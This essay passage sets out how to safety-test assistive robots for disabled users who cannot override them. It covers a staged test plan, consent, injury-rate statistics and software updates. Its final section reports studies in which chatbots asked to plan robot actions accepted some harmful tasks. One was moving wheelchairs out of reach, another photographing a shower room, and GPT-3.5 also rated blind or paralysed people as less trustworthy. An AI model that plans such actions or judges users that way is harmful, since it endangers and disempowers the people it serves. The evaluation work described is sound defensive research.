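Menon and colleagues tried EHAZOP with five university researchers and then with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered a robot that reminds people to take medicine, offers a video call if they seem lonely and suggests exercises if they have not moved for a while. They found hazards such as users forgetting that they had agreed to monitoring. They also found three that are missing from the British standard on robot ethics, including the risk that repeated prompts make people doubt their own feelings. Of the pupils who answered the question, 75%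 thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method.

This is weak evidence that EHAZOP finds more hazards than an ordinary conversation, because no group tried the same task without it. The groups also lacked time to use all the guide words, and neither workshop specifically recruited disabled people who might use such a robot. The method looks for ethical hazards, so a team still needs an ordinary HAZOP to find loose cables and frozen software. But EHAZOP is cheap and needs no robot. According to the website Stories and Computing, it also works for AI without a body, so residents could use it to examine a voice assistant that controls their doors.

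### A test sequence

Each stage below exposes the user to a little more risk than the last. A team moves on only when the current stage has gone well. If a problem ends a trial, the team fixes the cause and repeats that stage, along with any earlier stage the fix could affect.

| Stage | What the team measures | What ends the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis with users | Hazards found, and the protections that still work if the user cannot move | A serious hazard that only a working hand could stop |
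| Faults in simulation and on a dummy | Force on the dummy, distance moved and time to reach a safe state | A force above the user's limit, or a fault that leaves the machine in an unsafe state |
| Stop-signal trials | Missed stops, false stops and reaction times in each condition | Pain or exhaustion, or more missed stops than the team and user agreed to accept |
| Supervised use | Every injury, near miss, stop and intervention | An injury, or a missed stop while the machine is moving near the body |
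| Use with help at a stated distance | Problems the user solves alone, and how long the helper takes to arrive | A helper who arrives late, or a rescue from something the machine should have handled |
| Monitoring after sale | Hours of use, stops, interventions by others and the software version | A serious injury or a rise in missed stops, after which the maker withdraws that version or limits its use |

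Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the machine responds. In simulation, engineers can freeze a program or give the robot the wrong position for the user's mouth thousands of times without hurting anyone. RCareWorld, a simulator that Nanavati and colleagues describe, includes models of people with different disabilities in realistic homes, and its developers consulted people with limited movement, caregivers and health professionals. But a simulator contains only the faults that someone thought to include, and probably nobody would have included the worn adapter that disabled the Washington robot's stop button.

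The team should therefore repeat the tests on the real robot, with a dummy that has force sensors at its eyes and mouth. Besides loosening cables and draining the battery, they can cover the camera and restart the network in the middle of a bite. A dummy suits this stage because it cannot intervene, so the team can see what the robot does without help. It is a poor substitute for a disabled participant in a usability trial.

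Stop-signal trials need the real user, but the arm can move at a safe distance from them. The user stops the arm when it does something wrong, such as turning towards the wrong object. The team should not announce when the mistake will happen, because people react faster to a signal they expect. The team should test the user in bed and in the wheelchair, in the morning and in the evening, and with an empty and a full mouth.

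Tests should also continue over several weeks. In a survey by Fischer-Janzen et al., two participants said that their limitations varied from day to day. The team should not make anyone lose sleep or fall ill for a test, but a user can agree in advance to try a two-minute version on a bad day if they feel up to it. If they cannot manage even that, the robot needs another stop signal, or another person present, on such days.

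Testing also has to include enough attempts. If a user stops the arm successfully 30 times out of 30, the true rate of missed stops could still be about 10%. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, or a month of testing at ten attempts a day. The attempts also have to be spread across the different conditions, because a user who can reliably stop the arm from a wheelchair may not be able to stop it from bed.

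Tiring tests can distort their own results. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) describes a trial of shared control for a robot arm in which three wheelchair users took part. For them, the researchers removed the time limits set for non-disabled participants and replaced the full questionnaires with an interview, because filling in questionnaires can be tiring. In a stop-signal trial, researchers can avoid showing the user a clock, but they still have to time the response, because a robot's fork keeps moving while the user reacts.

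For supervised use, the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that the final usability test of a medical device include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants should use the device as independently as possible while observers record close calls as well as errors. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing among 15 people, but one that affects one in 100 has only a 14% chance. The test is therefore good at finding common difficulties but cannot rule out rare accidents.

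How a company defines a user group matters more here than for most products. A company could recruit 15 people with spinal cord injuries who all use a touchscreen, and learn nothing about people who use a mouth joystick. Treating the users of each access method as a separate group would avoid this, although it might be hard to find 15 people who steer with their eyes. In that case, the company could test with fewer people for longer and state in the instructions how many people used each method.

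In the next stage, the helper gradually moves further away. At first the helper might stay in the room but do something else, then move to the next room, and later leave the home for an hour. The team states the distance as a response time, such as "help arrives within 20 seconds", and checks it with unannounced calls. The machine has to keep the user safe for at least that long after any fault. A manufacturer should not advertise a robot for use alone unless someone has tested it with the helper further away than the next room.

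Once the robot is on sale, complaints are a poor measure of safety because many faults go unreported. The robot can count its own hours, stops and restarts, and the user needs a way to report "I tried to stop it and it did not stop" with one press or spoken phrase. A company can collect these counts without filming users. EU law already requires medical device makers to actively collect information about their devices in use instead of waiting for complaints.

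### Consent and ethics review

An ethics committee normally has to approve a trial before it starts. The University of Washington's review board approved both studies of the feeding robot, and the participants gave informed consent. Nanavati and colleagues also interviewed Ko's caregivers, and report that they gave informed consent too. Caregivers need to agree to any role they have in the safety plan as well, since relying on a caregiver to respond within 20 seconds restricts what that caregiver can do.

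A standard consent form may leave out things that a person who cannot override the robot needs to know. The researchers should explain who can stop the robot at each stage and how quickly, which faults they already know about, and who will feed the participant if the robot breaks down. If they plan surprise tests, the participant must agree to them beforehand but need not be told exactly when they will happen.

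A participant's consent must last throughout the study. Stopping the arm means "not now", so the participant needs a separate signal for "I want to leave the study". Someone who communicates with their eyes should choose this signal beforehand and practise it. Participants may also feel pressure to continue, for example because their caregiver enjoys the break or because they hope to keep the robot, so a researcher should ask them in private, on more than one day, whether they still want to take part.

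The hardest decision for a committee is whether to admit people at the highest risk. In the first trial of a robot that puts food in people's mouths, a committee has good reason to exclude anyone who cannot cough or spit. But if every later trial excludes them too, the first of them to use the robot will be customers, with no researcher present. It is usually better to admit them to a late trial, with a slower arm and a clinician in the room. If that is still too dangerous, the manufacturer should say plainly that nobody like them has tested the robot.

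### What hours without an injury prove

A successful trial says less about rare accidents than people tend to assume. Suppose injuries occur at random at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then

P(no injury) = e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly look for the rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so the 95% upper bound is

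r = 3/n

Nanavati and colleagues report that the Washington robot has fed people outside the laboratory for more than 15 hours. If nobody was injured in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/15 per hour, or one injury every five hours. The true rate is probably far lower, but these hours alone are too few to show that.

| Use without an injury | Hours | Highest rate the hours leave plausible |
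|---|---|---|
| The Washington trials | 15 | 1 in 5 hours |
| One home for a year, two hours a day | 730 | 1 in 240 hours |
| 100 homes for a year | 73,000 | 1 in 24,000 hours |
| 1,000 homes for about four years | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

The last row is the limit for performance level d, and level e would take 30 million hours. If one injury occurs during the trial, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the trial needs 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. The comparison with performance levels also makes the trial's results look better than they should, because those levels count failures of a safety function even if nobody is hurt. To count such failures, the team has to test the force limiter regularly, not just wait for an injury.

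Even these figures apply only if the test hours resemble how people will actually use the device. Hours with a researcher on standby are only partial evidence of how safe the device is when the user is alone, and a thousand hours with one skilled user provide little evidence about other people. In a short trial, near misses are more informative than injuries. The Washington arm made its two large swings during just under five hours of campus meals, and no calculation based on injuries would have revealed the problem.

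No trial can run for millions of hours, so most of the evidence about rare accidents has to come from the design and from tests of separate parts. Suppose a fork can injure someone's eye only if the software aims at the wrong place and the force limit fails at the same moment. If the robot feeds people for 300 hours without aiming at an eye, aiming errors probably occur less than once in 100 hours. A test rig that presses on the force sensor every ten seconds can make about 300,000 presses in five weeks. If the limit works every time, it probably fails less than once in 100,000 presses. Together, these results suggest fewer than one injury in 10 million hours.

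That argument fails if one cause can produce both errors, as when a single computer controls both the aim and the force limit and freezes. The designer then has to use wiring diagrams and fault injection, rather than statistics, to show that the two are separate. The rig needs to test old sensors as well as new ones. Manufacturers have failure data for ordinary parts such as relays and brakes from years of use in other machines, but no comparable data exist for a face detector in a particular person's kitchen.

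### When the software changes

Evidence about a mechanical part accumulates because the part stays much the same from year to year, but an update can completely change a learned model. The new version may find most faces better and still fail on one user's glasses or ventilator mask, and the old version's safety record can't rule this out. If a company updates the model every month in 1,000 robots that each run for two hours a day, each version runs for only about 60,000 hours. Even if no one is injured in that time, the injury rate could plausibly be as high as one in 20,000 hours, however many years the robots have been on sale.

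The test rig results remain valid as long as the update does not change the force limit, which is another reason to keep safety functions outside the model. To test the parts that do change, the company can run the new version on recordings from each user's home, with the user's permission, and compare its errors with those of the old version. It can then release the update to a few supervised users before the rest. Users should be able to postpone an update until someone is with them, and to go back to the previous version if it is still safe.

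Regulators have begun to plan for such changes. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explains how the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test and introduce them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them in the original one.

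Such a plan saves users from waiting months for a correction, but if its tests require only better average accuracy, it would permit an update that makes the robot worse for one person. For people who cannot push the arm away, the plan should limit errors for each group of users and require the stop signal to be checked again after every update. Neither rule covers a household robot sold as an ordinary consumer product, unless the AI falls into a high-risk category.

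When developers use a language model through a cloud service, the provider may change the model without asking them. They need a contract that keeps the model version unchanged, or a way to detect a change and switch off the functions that depend on the model.

### Testing planners built on language models

Tests of a language model that plans a robot's actions need to cover its judgement as well as its reliability. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots to imagine controlling a robot and to rate whether tasks were acceptable, including 31 harmful ones such as theft and blackmail. Of the harmful tasks, Microsoft's Copilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten.

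The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner. The instruction did not mention the owners' permission. It also sounds like ordinary tidying, which may be why even the most cautious chatbot accepted it. For someone in bed who cannot walk, a wheelchair in the far corner is out of reach until another person comes. Harmless wording misled some of the chatbots elsewhere too. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

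The study also tested whether language models treated people differently when a prompt mentioned a personal characteristic. GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for a robot, and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, did the same for people who do not speak. An assistive robot usually needs information about its user's disability. If its planner gives more weight to a speaking visitor than to a user who types, the user could lose control of the robot even if the equipment works properly.

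The study is limited because Azeem and colleagues ran both versions of each safety prompt only once, no robot moved, and the chatbots date from December 2023. When the universities publicised the work, King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* described such robots as "currently unsafe" for general use. Writing for Carnegie Mellon in November, Lindahl (2025) quoted Hundt as saying that refusing harmful commands is "not something these robots can reliably do right now". Those statements went further than the evidence, because the models were almost two years old by then. The results are a good reason to test current models on the same tasks, but they cannot show how current models would do.

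Azeem and colleagues also consider a model unsafe for general use on a robot if it gives a single dangerous answer. Probably no system that accepts free-form speech would ever pass this test, since someone will always find a sentence that misleads it, but that is a reason to limit what the robot can do rather than to relax the test. Azeem and colleagues suggest approving such robots for particular tasks and settings if nobody can show that they are safe in general.

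A newer test comes closer to how a robot would use a language model. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the model controls a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and several medical devices. It receives a description of the room and a list of 11 skills, followed by one harmful instruction, and must either refuse or produce a plan the robot could carry out. This measures safety better than asking the model for its opinion, because a model may call an action unacceptable and still plan it.

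Each instruction starts a new session, so the test cannot detect harm that builds up over several innocent requests. A visitor might ask the robot to free a socket for a phone charger, and the plug it removes might belong to the mattress pump. The test also assumes that the robot carries out every valid command correctly, which real robots do not.

Developers of home robots could extend this set-up to people who cannot step in by asking the robot to tidy away a wheelchair, a stop switch or a call button while its owner is in bed. They could also have a visitor contradict the user, or have the user say "stop" halfway through a plan and check that the planner does not resume the plan a moment later. They should repeat each case many times with different wording, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Even if the robot refused 300 times in a row, a failure rate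 of 1% would still be plausible. A fixed rule outside the language model should therefore prevent the robot from moving the wheelchair, the switch or the call button out of reach until the user has confirmed the move through their own access method.
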